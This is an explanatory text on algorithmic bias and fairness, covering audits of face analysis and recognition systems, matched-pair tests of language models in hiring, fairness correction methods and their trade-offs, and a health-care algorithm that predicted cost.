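*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of a commercial AI product, tested software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that errors were going unnoticed because existing test sets contained so few dark-skinned people. In two common test sets, 79.6% and 86.2% of the subjects had lighter skin.

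They therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and populations towards opposite ends of the skin-colour range. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru called the three lightest types "lighter" and the others "darker", and labelled gender from names, titles and appearance. In spring 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, with these error rates:

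| | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's product was nearly 94% accurate overall, but it misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women. The test set included about 270 darker-skinned women, which gives that error rate a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points, too small for chance to explain the gap.

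Photo quality could have caused the difference in error rates, because the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and the parliament members' skin types varied widely. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. This is good evidence against the photo-quality explanation, though the South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could be as high as about 10%. The audit also couldn't show whether skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that facial shape or hairstyles missing from the training data may have contributed.

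They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names the following February. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the products again in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall accuracy also improved, so the companies didn't have to make the products worse for lighter-skinned men to narrow the gap.

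Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the original audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither made a mistake on lighter-skinned men. These two products had error patterns much like those of the named products before the audit, which suggests that publicity made a difference. The comparison is small, though, and nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products might have been improving too. The researchers also chose them deliberately, Amazon because police were using its product and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit.

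The improvement might not extend to other faces either. The companies never received the test set, but the paper described it well enough for them to rebuild it from parliamentary websites. A company can also fix its gender classifier without fixing the software police use to identify suspects.

### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition systems compare photographs to decide whether they show the same person. A phone makes a one-to-one comparison with its owner's face, while a police force may search a database of millions. In a search, a false positive returns the wrong person, and a false negative misses a person who is in the database.

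The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. In 2019, NIST found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, far more than false negative rates did. The pattern persists in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (updated December 2025). Leading algorithms are very accurate but generally produce more false positives for women, for African and Asian faces, and for the old and very young.

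The gap in false positive rates between groups varies widely by algorithm. With one, searches for women born in East Asia produced false positives about 200 times as often as searches for women born in Eastern Europe. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of the East European women. Large gaps are therefore avoidable, and some developers have reduced theirs since 2019. A buyer needs results for the exact version in use, since NIST tests prototypes and police may still run old software. NIST's Grother lists the continued use of outdated algorithms as a risk.

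These ratios also depend on who is in the database. If two faces from the same group falsely match with probability FMR, and the database contains n people from that group, the chance that a search returns the wrong person is approximately

false positive rate ≈ n × FMR

NIST gives the example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where false matches occur once in 100,000 comparisons for women and once in 10 million for men. The false positive rate is about 20% for women (18% by the exact formula) and 0.8% for men, even though men are the majority. In NIST's test database, East Asian women outnumbered East European women by more than three to one. Adjusting for this reduces the 200-fold gap between the two groups to roughly 60-fold per comparison.

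NIST had no data on ethnicity, so it used country of birth instead and chose countries with little recent migration from other continents. The results don't necessarily apply to people born in London or Chicago. The photographs in these searches were good, so the false positives can occur even without poor photography. NIST attributes them to developers training on insufficiently diverse data and not training for equal false positive rates. Poor photographs matter more for false negatives, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin.

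#### Police systems in the UK

In December 2025, the UK Home Office published tests of the tool that police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, found that at a low threshold the tool's false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men, so a comparison by race alone would have understated the rate for Black women. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement without statistically significant bias.

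The Guardian reported that police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 because of the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In 2023 the same laboratory had tested the live system that scans passers-by in London. It found no statistically significant racial difference at the threshold the police were using, but more false positives for Black people at lower thresholds. A claim that a system is unbiased therefore needs to specify the threshold. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate.

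#### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States connected with face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

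The count of nine wrongful arrests is a minimum, because a person may never learn that face recognition led to their arrest. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many searches police made and how many arrests followed. The count also doesn't show how much of the harm came from differences in accuracy between groups. Many police searches have had no similarity threshold. They return a fixed number of similar faces, so if the culprit isn't in the database, every face returned is wrong. An officer then has to rule these people out, and in Woodruff's case the footage should have been enough to rule her out.

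The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot alleged shoplifters, and staff confronted customers because of false matches. US regulators banned it from using the technology in its stores for five years. They found higher false positive rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. Nearly everyone who enters a shop is innocent, so even a low false positive rate can affect many customers.

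### Matched-pair tests

Hiring decisions can't be checked against a correct answer, as face matches can, because nobody knows for certain who would have been good at the job. A **matched-pair test** avoids this problem by comparing the decisions on two cases that are identical except for a signal of a protected attribute, such as a name. If the decisions differ consistently, the signal caused the difference, whatever the right decision would have been.

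The method comes from experiments on human employers. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each résumé a name more common among either white or Black Americans. The callback rate was 9.7% for résumés with white-sounding names and 6.5% for the others, so a white-sounding name raised the rate by about 50%.

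An employer would notice two identical applications, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés and relied on randomisation to make the groups comparable. A language model processes separate requests independently, so an auditor can send it the same résumé twice and change only the name, which makes the test much more precise. Suppose she submits each of 1,000 résumés under both a white-sounding and a Black-sounding name, and the result is the same for 960 of them. In 30 pairs only the white-sounding name gets an interview, and in 10 only the Black-sounding name does. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2. If she had used 2,000 unrelated résumés and around 30% had got interviews, the margin would have been about 4 points, and she could have missed the effect.

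A name can also suggest social class or age, so a difference in results between "Emily" and "Lakisha" isn't purely an effect of race. Changing only the name also doesn't measure the effect of proxies elsewhere in the résumé, because both versions contain the same school and address.

Auditors can vary other signals. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, gave seven language models pairs of interview answers with the same content, one confident and the other full of phrases like "I think" and "perhaps". The hedged answers scored 2.610 on average and the confident ones 3.276, which makes the hedged scores about 20% lower. (The paper's abstract says 25.6%, which is about how much higher the confident scores were.)

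The models clearly penalised hedging, but this is weak evidence of bias against women. The researchers cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. In a 200-word answer, the difference is less than half a hedge. Some employers might also reasonably prefer confident answers for some jobs.

### Why studies of hiring disagree

Studies of language models in hiring have reached conflicting conclusions, most clearly about gender. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) changed the names on more than 500 résumés to test three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. White-associated names did better in 85.1% of the comparisons, and women's names in 11.1%.

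Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five chat models score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores than white men. The resulting differences in the chance of being hired were about one to three percentage points.

The figures measure different things, so they look further apart than they are. Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% is the share of comparisons that favoured white-associated names, so even a small preference would produce a very high figure if it recurred in almost every comparison. An and colleagues instead reported the size of the effect. The two studies broadly agree on Black men but found opposite effects for gender.

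The type of model may be part of the reason. Developers train chat models to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers, which could push their scores towards women, while embedding models mostly learn which texts are similar. The effect of a score difference also depends on the task. If an employer interviews only the top ten applicants, a tiny difference can keep someone from getting an interview, but it may change nothing if everyone who scores above a seven gets one. The prompt matters too. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that models that had seemed unbiased showed bias again when given realistic hiring prompts.

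Anzenberg and colleagues instead compared groups of real applicants. They gave nine language models about 10,000 résumé-job pairs with names and other personal details removed. Candidates who scored at or above the median counted as selected. The lowest impact ratio for race ranged from 0.640 to 0.809 across the language models, while Eightfold's own product, Match Score, had a ratio of 0.957.

These ratios can't show how names affect a model's selections, because the models weren't given names. They could reflect proxies in the résumés, real differences in experience, or both. The ratios also compare different groups than the name studies did. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 compares its selection rates for Native American (59.3%) and Asian (76.6%) candidates. Its rates for Black and white candidates were much closer, at 65.9% and 68.5%, so the headline ratio doesn't describe the gap between those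 two groups.

Small groups make the ratios less certain. GPT-4o failed the four-fifths rule, but its ratio had a margin of error of 0.071. DeepSeek R1 passed at 0.809, with a margin of error of 0.040. Either model's true ratio could be on the other side of 0.8. Comparing the lowest and highest of seven groups also tends to exaggerate the gap, since chance pushes some groups down and others up.

Eightfold has a stake in the comparison. Match Score was also the most accurate at predicting which candidates employers had advanced or hired, but those employers may have seen its ratings when they decided. An independent test on another company's applicants would be more convincing. By late 2026, newer models had replaced most of those tested in these studies, so none of the figures reliably describes a tool an employer would buy now.

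### What outputs can't show

Most of these auditors could see only a system's inputs and outputs. That is enough to establish a disparity, and a matched pair of inputs that differ in only one signal can show that the signal caused it. But auditors can test only the signals they think of. A hiring tool that ignores names could still mark down résumés that mention a women's chess club, and an auditor wouldn't find out unless she tested résumés that mention one.

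Hidden settings can also change the measured error rate. Microsoft and Face++ returned only "male" or "female", without a score, so Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't calculate error rates at other thresholds. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The 2018 follow-up measured 16.97%. IBM's figure would be relevant only to customers who discard the less certain answers.

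Outsiders may also breach a product's terms of service by testing it, and they often can't access the finished product. An employer may add its own instructions to a language model, reject some applicants before using the model, and let a recruiter overrule its output. Testing the underlying model reveals little about these steps. The employer has the logs and could test the whole process, but it may not want to publish what it finds.

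#### Questions about bias and decisions about people

Many bias benchmarks test a model's answers to questions or its agreement with statements, not its decisions about people. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented ten language models with statements about work, in 12 languages. They mirrored the statements, so that a model responded both to a claim favouring women as managers and to the same claim about men. Without the mirrored versions, a model that agrees with everything would appear biased towards whichever group the statement favoured.

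All ten models favoured female managers and older workers. They rejected one version of a claim more strongly than they endorsed its opposite, so a test with only one version would have misjudged the strength of the preference. Many of the 43,200 responses are near-copies, because the researchers repeated each statement 30 times with different introductory and closing instructions and switched off the models' randomness. The responses are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be.

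A model that prefers female managers in such a test won't necessarily score women's résumés higher. It may have learned which answer sounds acceptable when asked directly about women, and scoring a résumé doesn't involve that question. An and colleagues did find higher scores for women when the models could see names. But in Eightfold's test, which removed names, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick selected 55.8% of men and 51.8% of women, and GPT-4o selected almost equal shares of each. Eightfold's prompt also told every model, in capital letters, not to judge candidates by gender or race.

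## Correcting a model's disparities

A company whose hiring tool passes 60% of men and 45% of women could stop using the tool, or try to correct it by changing the training data, the training objective or the model's output. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) calls these three approaches by their usual names, pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. The choice often depends on access, since a developer can try all three, but a college or police force that buys a finished product can usually change only the output.

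### Changing the training data

**Reweighing**, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012, keeps every training case but makes some cases count for more than others:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Each case's weight is the share of cases that would have its combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually have it. Suppose women are half of a company's past applicants, the company hired 40% of all applicants, and hired women make up 10% of applicants. If sex and hiring were unrelated, hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of applicants, so each of them gets a weight of 20% / 10% = 2.

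| | Share of cases | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hired | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| Women, rejected | 40% | 0.75 | 30% |
| Men, hired | 30% | 0.67 | 20% |
| Men, rejected | 20% | 1.5 | 30% |

The company hired 20% of the women and 60% of the men. In the weighted data both rates are 40%.

Reweighting needs no change to the training software, and Amsterdam used it on a model for welfare checks. But a model trained on the weighted data may still select more men. If experienced applicants did better within each sex, and more of the men were experienced, the model will learn to score experienced applicants higher. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, whose own method is described next, found that models trained on corrected data often still treated groups quite unequally.

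Rare combinations also cause problems. If hired women were only 5 of 1,000 cases, each would get a weight of 40, and the model would learn to recognize successful female applicants from five people. Reweighing also assumes that the gap in the labels shouldn't be there. That is plausible for past hiring decisions, but if a disease really is more common in one group, reweighing makes the model learn the wrong rates.

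### Constraining the training

Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Constrained training looks for the model with the fewest errors among those that stay within a fairness limit. For demographic parity the problem is

minimise error(h) subject to |P(h selects | group a) − P(h selects)| ≤ ε for every group a

where h is the model and ε is the gap that the developer will tolerate. If the model selects half of all applicants and ε is 0.05, each group's rate has to be between 45% and 55%. A developer who prefers equalized odds puts limits on the error rates instead.

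Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to solve such problems with a series of ordinary training runs:

1. Train a model for accuracy alone.
2. Measure each group's gap and raise a penalty on every limit that the model breaks.
3. Turn the penalties into costs on individual cases, so that selecting someone from an under-selected group becomes cheaper, and train again.
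4. Repeat, averaging the models so far, until further changes to the model or the penalties would make almost no difference.

Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and the penalties have produced a discount of 0.3 for selecting women. Rejecting a woman who has a 40% chance of being qualified has an expected loss of 0.4. Selecting her has an expected loss of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the next model would select her. The discount lowers the threshold for selecting women from 50% to 35%.

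The method is guaranteed to produce a result with close to the lowest training error possible within the limits. That result is a mixture of models, and the system picks one at random for each decision. Two identical applicants can therefore get different answers, which would be hard to explain to the one who was rejected.

The finished system doesn't need data on anyone's group, which helps if an employer isn't allowed to ask for it. But a model that isn't given sex can favour women only through features that are more common among women, so the adjustment also benefits men who have those features and doesn't benefit women who lack them. The method also can't enforce calibration or predictive parity, because these depend on which people the model selects.

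### Changing the output

The simplest way to correct a finished model is to give each group its own cut-off. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed choosing the cut-offs to satisfy equalized odds or a weaker condition called **equal opportunity**, under which qualified people in every group have the same chance of acceptance.

Suppose four applicants in each of two groups are qualified for a job. Those in the first group score 9, 8, 7 and 5, and those in the second score 8, 6, 5 and 4. A common cut-off of 7 accepts three from the first group and one from the second. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 5 accepts three from each. This achieves equal opportunity without retraining the model, though the lower cut-off probably lets in more unqualified applicants too.

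Equalized odds is harder to achieve because the false positive rates also have to match, and a simple cut-off for each group may not equalise both error rates. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising some decisions, which can add many errors if only yes-or-no flags are available. In the invented example used earlier to compare fairness measures, the system caught 60% of the people with the outcome in both groups, but its false positive rate was 40% in group A and 17.1% in group B. One way to equalise the rates is to clear 21% of group B's flagged members at random and flag 32% of its unflagged members. Group B's false positives then rise from 120 to 280, and errors across both groups rise from 640 to 800. No other way of equalising the rates from the flags gives fewer errors, and the system would make just as many if it flagged nobody. Using the underlying scores usually adds fewer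 errors, because scores contain more information than flags.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the decision-maker bear the cost of an inaccurate model. When a lender's model is inaccurate for a minority, the harm normally falls on that minority's creditworthy members. Under equalized odds, the lender also loses money, which gives it a reason to collect better data.

Group cut-offs require the system to know each person's group when it decides, and in some settings they may be unlawful.

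### Levelling down

The employer in the example could also have achieved equal opportunity by raising the first group's cut-off to 9, which would accept one qualified applicant from each group. Two qualified people would lose jobs and nobody would gain one. Philosophers call this **levelling down**, and it is an old objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools to everyone instead of integrating them.

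Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that common fairness methods routinely reduce disparities by making outcomes worse for the better-off group. Their main example is a screening system that misses more lung cancers in Black patients than in white ones. A hospital can reclassify borderline Black patients as high-risk, accepting some unnecessary scans to find more cancers. Eventually, further reclassification produces too many false alarms. If the goal is equality, the software can close the remaining gap by reclassifying white patients as low-risk, which misses more of their cancers without helping any Black patients.

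Software changes predictions in both groups because it searches for the correction that reduces accuracy least. Accuracy falls least when the changed predictions are borderline ones, where the model is hardly better than a coin toss, and both groups have some. Changing five borderline predictions in each group reduces accuracy less than changing ten in one group, because the model would be more confident about the last five of those ten.

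Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits. With Fairlearn they used Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm on US census data, and with IBM's AI Fairness 360 they used reweighing on German credit data. In each case the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. A standard fairness report gives only the gap between groups, so it would not have shown the fall. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a study of image classifiers by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods lowered the average rate of correct detection for every group.

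The toolkit results are weaker evidence than the image study because one group did gain. The census task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, so a lower rate for men doesn't deprive anyone of anything. Whether the fall would matter in a real system depends on what a positive prediction leads to.

#### Replies to the objection

Sometimes one group can gain only if another loses. If the employer has four jobs to fill, it can't hire three qualified people from each group. Cut-offs of 8 and 6 would accept two from each, and the first group's loss would be the second group's gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this for scarce goods such as jobs and university places. Their objection is to losses that help no one, as in cancer screening, where finding one patient's tumour doesn't use up the software's ability to find another's. (Scanner time may be scarce, but then the hospital is rationing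 scans and the employer's reasoning applies.)

Levelling down can also be a form of pressure. To support same-sex couples, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute. A developer could hold back a model's performance for the majority until it works for everyone. Unlike these deliberate and temporary choices, the losses in the toolkits are side effects that few users would notice.

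A more practical reply is to change the constraint. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates, such as requiring the system to accept at least 75% of qualified applicants in every group. Raising the first group's cut-off to 9 does nothing to meet that requirement, so the requirement gives no reason to raise it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests still requiring equality but adding a condition that no group may end up worse off than it would have been without correction.

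Minimum rates usually reduce accuracy more than ordinary constraints do for the same reduction in the gap. On the census data, Mittelstadt and colleagues raised women's positive rate to the level that ordinary demographic parity would have given them, without lowering men's rate or accuracy. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. They measured this on the training data, so the results on new people could be messier. Somebody also has to choose the minimum and pay for meeting it, for example by funding more scans.

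### Small and overlapping groups

A correction for women and a separate correction for older people can interfere with each other, because some people are older women. **Multicalibration**, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, deals with this by requiring scores to be accurate in every group of a large, overlapping collection. For each group g and score v, the condition is

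|average outcome − v| ≤ α among members of g who score v

where α is a small tolerance. The collection might include women, people over 50, women over 50, and every other combination of recorded characteristics.

The algorithm starts from an existing model and searches for a group and score that break the condition. If women over 50 with a score of 0.3 have the outcome 40% of the time, it raises their scores to 0.4. This may upset the calibration of another group, so the algorithm searches again. The process must end, because moving the scores of a share s of all people by their average error δ lowers the model's mean squared error by sδ². If every correction affects at least 1% of people and moves their scores by at least 0.05, each one lowers the mean squared error by at least 0.000025. That error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 40,000 corrections.

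Multicalibration needs a lot of data. Measuring a 30% outcome rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 people, so with ten equally filled score bands, each group needs about 3,200 members. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the developer needs about 320,000 records. Checking thousands of groups takes even more data, because otherwise the corrections could fit chance patterns. Ferrara describes a "no-power zone" in which a group is too small for a test to detect a disparity of a given size, and multicalibration can't correct errors that nobody can detect. Multicalibration also doesn't resolve the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

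### Six corrections at a Canadian college

Colleges buy early warning systems to pick out new students who may not finish their programme, so that advisers can offer them help. The college usually can't see or change the vendor's model. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a college could still correct the model's disparities.

They used 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario, 97,599 of them domestic and 70,951 international. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's product, so they trained substitute models of the same general type on half the records. They used another quarter to calibrate the scores and set up the corrections, and tested the results on the remaining 42,138. They treated the trained models as sealed, so none of the six corrections could inspect or retrain them, though one used the students' data to build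 a rough approximation of them.

The table gives the results for domestic and international students. "Missed" is the share of non-completing students whom the system failed to flag.

| Correction | Flagged, domestic | Flagged, international | Missed, domestic | Missed, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| GetFair (one retuned threshold for everyone) | 20.6% | 8.4% | 49.9% | 56.4% |
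| Decoupled classifiers (a small extra model for each group) | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option (changes borderline predictions by group) | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Modification with bias scores (flips predictions that look biased) | 24.4% | 8.8% | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Bias mitigation (replaces predictions that seem to depend on group) | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction (group thresholds that aim to flag half of each group) | 53.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

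The uncorrected system flagged domestic students nearly three times as often as international students, and it missed a larger share of the international students who were struggling. Decoupled classifiers changed no predictions here. Conformal prediction came closest to flagging equal shares of both groups and missed far fewer struggling students, but only by flagging about half of all new students. At that rate, a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to contact about 100 students per adviser in the first weeks of term.

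Reject option and bias mitigation widened the gap in flagging. Both are supposed to give a disadvantaged group more favourable predictions, and the researchers' versions treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already rated them more likely to succeed. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, which took hundreds of these students off the advisers' lists. It did the same in each of 20 runs with different random settings.

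The researchers then reran both methods with the less favourably rated group, domestic students, marked as disadvantaged. Reject option now narrowed the gap in flagging from 16.1 points to 8.6, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because other parts of the code also assumed that the disadvantaged group was a minority.

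It's debatable whether a prediction of success is an advantage. A flag may stigmatise a student who is doing well, but it is also how a struggling student gets help. The corrections treat a favourable prediction as the benefit, which makes sense for a loan but much less sense for a support programme.

The gender results show how a fairness measure can improve while students get less help. Modification with bias scores made the system wrongly flag nearly equal shares of successful women and men, but only because it flagged hardly anyone. The share of struggling students it missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% for women and from 40.6% to 73.4% for men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the figures on a dashboard converge while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse.

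Only 154 students had their gender recorded as unknown, a category that combines non-binary students with missing data, and 42 of them were in the test set. Before any correction, the system wrongly flagged 33.3% of those who succeeded, compared with 3.4% of successful women. Three corrections appeared to improve this to 27.8%, but the published rates imply that only 18 of the 42 students succeeded, so the improvement was one fewer student wrongly flagged.

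The study covers one college and simulates the constraints of a vendor contract. The researchers couldn't check whether their models' predictions resemble the real product's, and they don't expect the exact error rates to apply elsewhere. They had no usable data on race or disability, and their label is crude because it counts a student who transferred to another university as a failure. They adapted several published methods to work without access to the model and chose the 50% target for conformal prediction themselves, so the results don't show that the original methods would fail if their developers used them. A college could still easily repeat the mistake over group size, because nothing in the output would reveal it.

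### Accuracy and changing populations

Four of the six corrections kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the uncorrected level, about 84%, mostly because they changed so little. Using bias scores to meet the gender limit reduced accuracy to 79.3%.

The accuracy lost in correcting a disparity depends on the fairness measure as well as the method. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so better prediction makes that measure easier to meet. Demographic parity can require mistakes even from a perfect predictor. In the invented groups of 1,000 with base rates of 50% and 30%, such a predictor would have to misclassify 200 people to flag the same share of each group.

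Measured accuracy can also mislead, because it compares predictions with recorded outcomes. If an employer's past decisions were biased against women, a model that corrects the bias will disagree with those records more often, which lowers its measured accuracy. Reducing a disparity also does not always require giving up accuracy, as the face analysis companies showed when they released better products.

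A correction fitted to one year's applicants may not suit the next year's. Suppose the employer keeps its cut-offs at 7 for the first group and 5 for the second, but the second group's qualified applicants now score 9, 8, 7 and 5, just like the first group's. The employer will accept all four of them but only three from the first group, so the disparity now favors the second group.

International enrolment at Ontario's colleges grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019, and the federal government capped student visas in 2024. The researchers trained and tested on students from the same years, and their records from the Ontario college end in 2023, so the results don't show how well the corrections would work on students admitted after the cap. Some fairness research doesn't test on new people at all. Zietlow and colleagues found that none of the image-classification methods they examined had used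 data separate from the training set to estimate error rates, even though such models can fit their training images almost perfectly. A college or employer would have to recheck its thresholds with each new intake, which takes several years when the outcome is graduation.

### Privacy and safety

Every method described here requires data on people's groups at some stage, so a company that avoids collecting data on race to protect privacy makes racial disparities harder to correct. Techniques that protect the data can also cause disparities. **Differential privacy** adds random noise during training to make it hard to tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. The noise can obscure patterns that appear in only a few records, so the model may lose more accuracy for small groups.

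Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes two studies of this conflict. Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of faces. Differential privacy improved privacy on all four sets but reduced fairness and accuracy, with accuracy falling by 33 percentage points in some configurations. Changes intended to improve fairness worked only on the set with the most uneven mix of people and made the models less robust to disturbances. Exposing the models to more varied images had the fewest side effects.

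Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging patient records. In a test with Alzheimer's scans, stronger privacy protection reduced accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. Methods that used encryption instead of noise kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power, so more computing power can partly resolve the conflict between privacy and fairness.

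The evidence on safety is thinner. Cecchini and colleagues (2024) scored 11 language models, all now well out of date, on accuracy, robustness and avoiding toxic output. GPT-4 scored highest on accuracy and robustness, but Llama 2 7B scored highest on avoiding toxic output, at 0.98 out of 1. Mistral 7B was fairly robust but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxic output. These models came from different companies and differed in size and training data, so the comparison can't show that making a model safer made it less accurate. The study also didn't measure disparities between groups. Researchers would have to compare the same model's decisions before and after safety training to find out whether the training affects fairness.

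## Unfairness in what a system predicts and how it is used

None of the corrections described above change the label, or **target**, that a model learns to predict. But the target often differs somewhat from what the decision-maker cares about. For example, a hospital wants to know who needs care, but its records show much more reliably who had large bills. If the mismatch is worse for one group, a model can predict its target equally well for every group and still harm that one. A fairness measure that uses the same target won't reveal the problem.

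### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). Unusually for outside researchers, they had its inputs, scores and prediction target, and records of what happened to the patients.

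The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

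At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. Based on earlier medical studies, the difference in blood sugar alone would imply a 30% difference in death rates.

The cause was the software's target, a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The scores were roughly calibrated for cost, so Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, for example, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Selection rates would not have raised concern for Black patients either. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those put forward automatically, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as everyone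 else.

But Black patients were sicker, and they cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were. Lack of insurance can't explain the lower spending, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including transport problems, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some of them got treatment late.

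#### Changing the target

To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of patients put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Better software wouldn't achieve this, because the swaps used patients' actual health in the year the software was trying to predict.

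In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, changing only the target, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
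| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the selected patients accounted for less of the total spending. That matters to a health system that wants to save money, though total cost may be the wrong target even for that purpose, because care programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and increase spending on things like primary care.

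The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, because people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits despite being sicker, so the count may still understate their needs.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the same features and training process but changed the target to one that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

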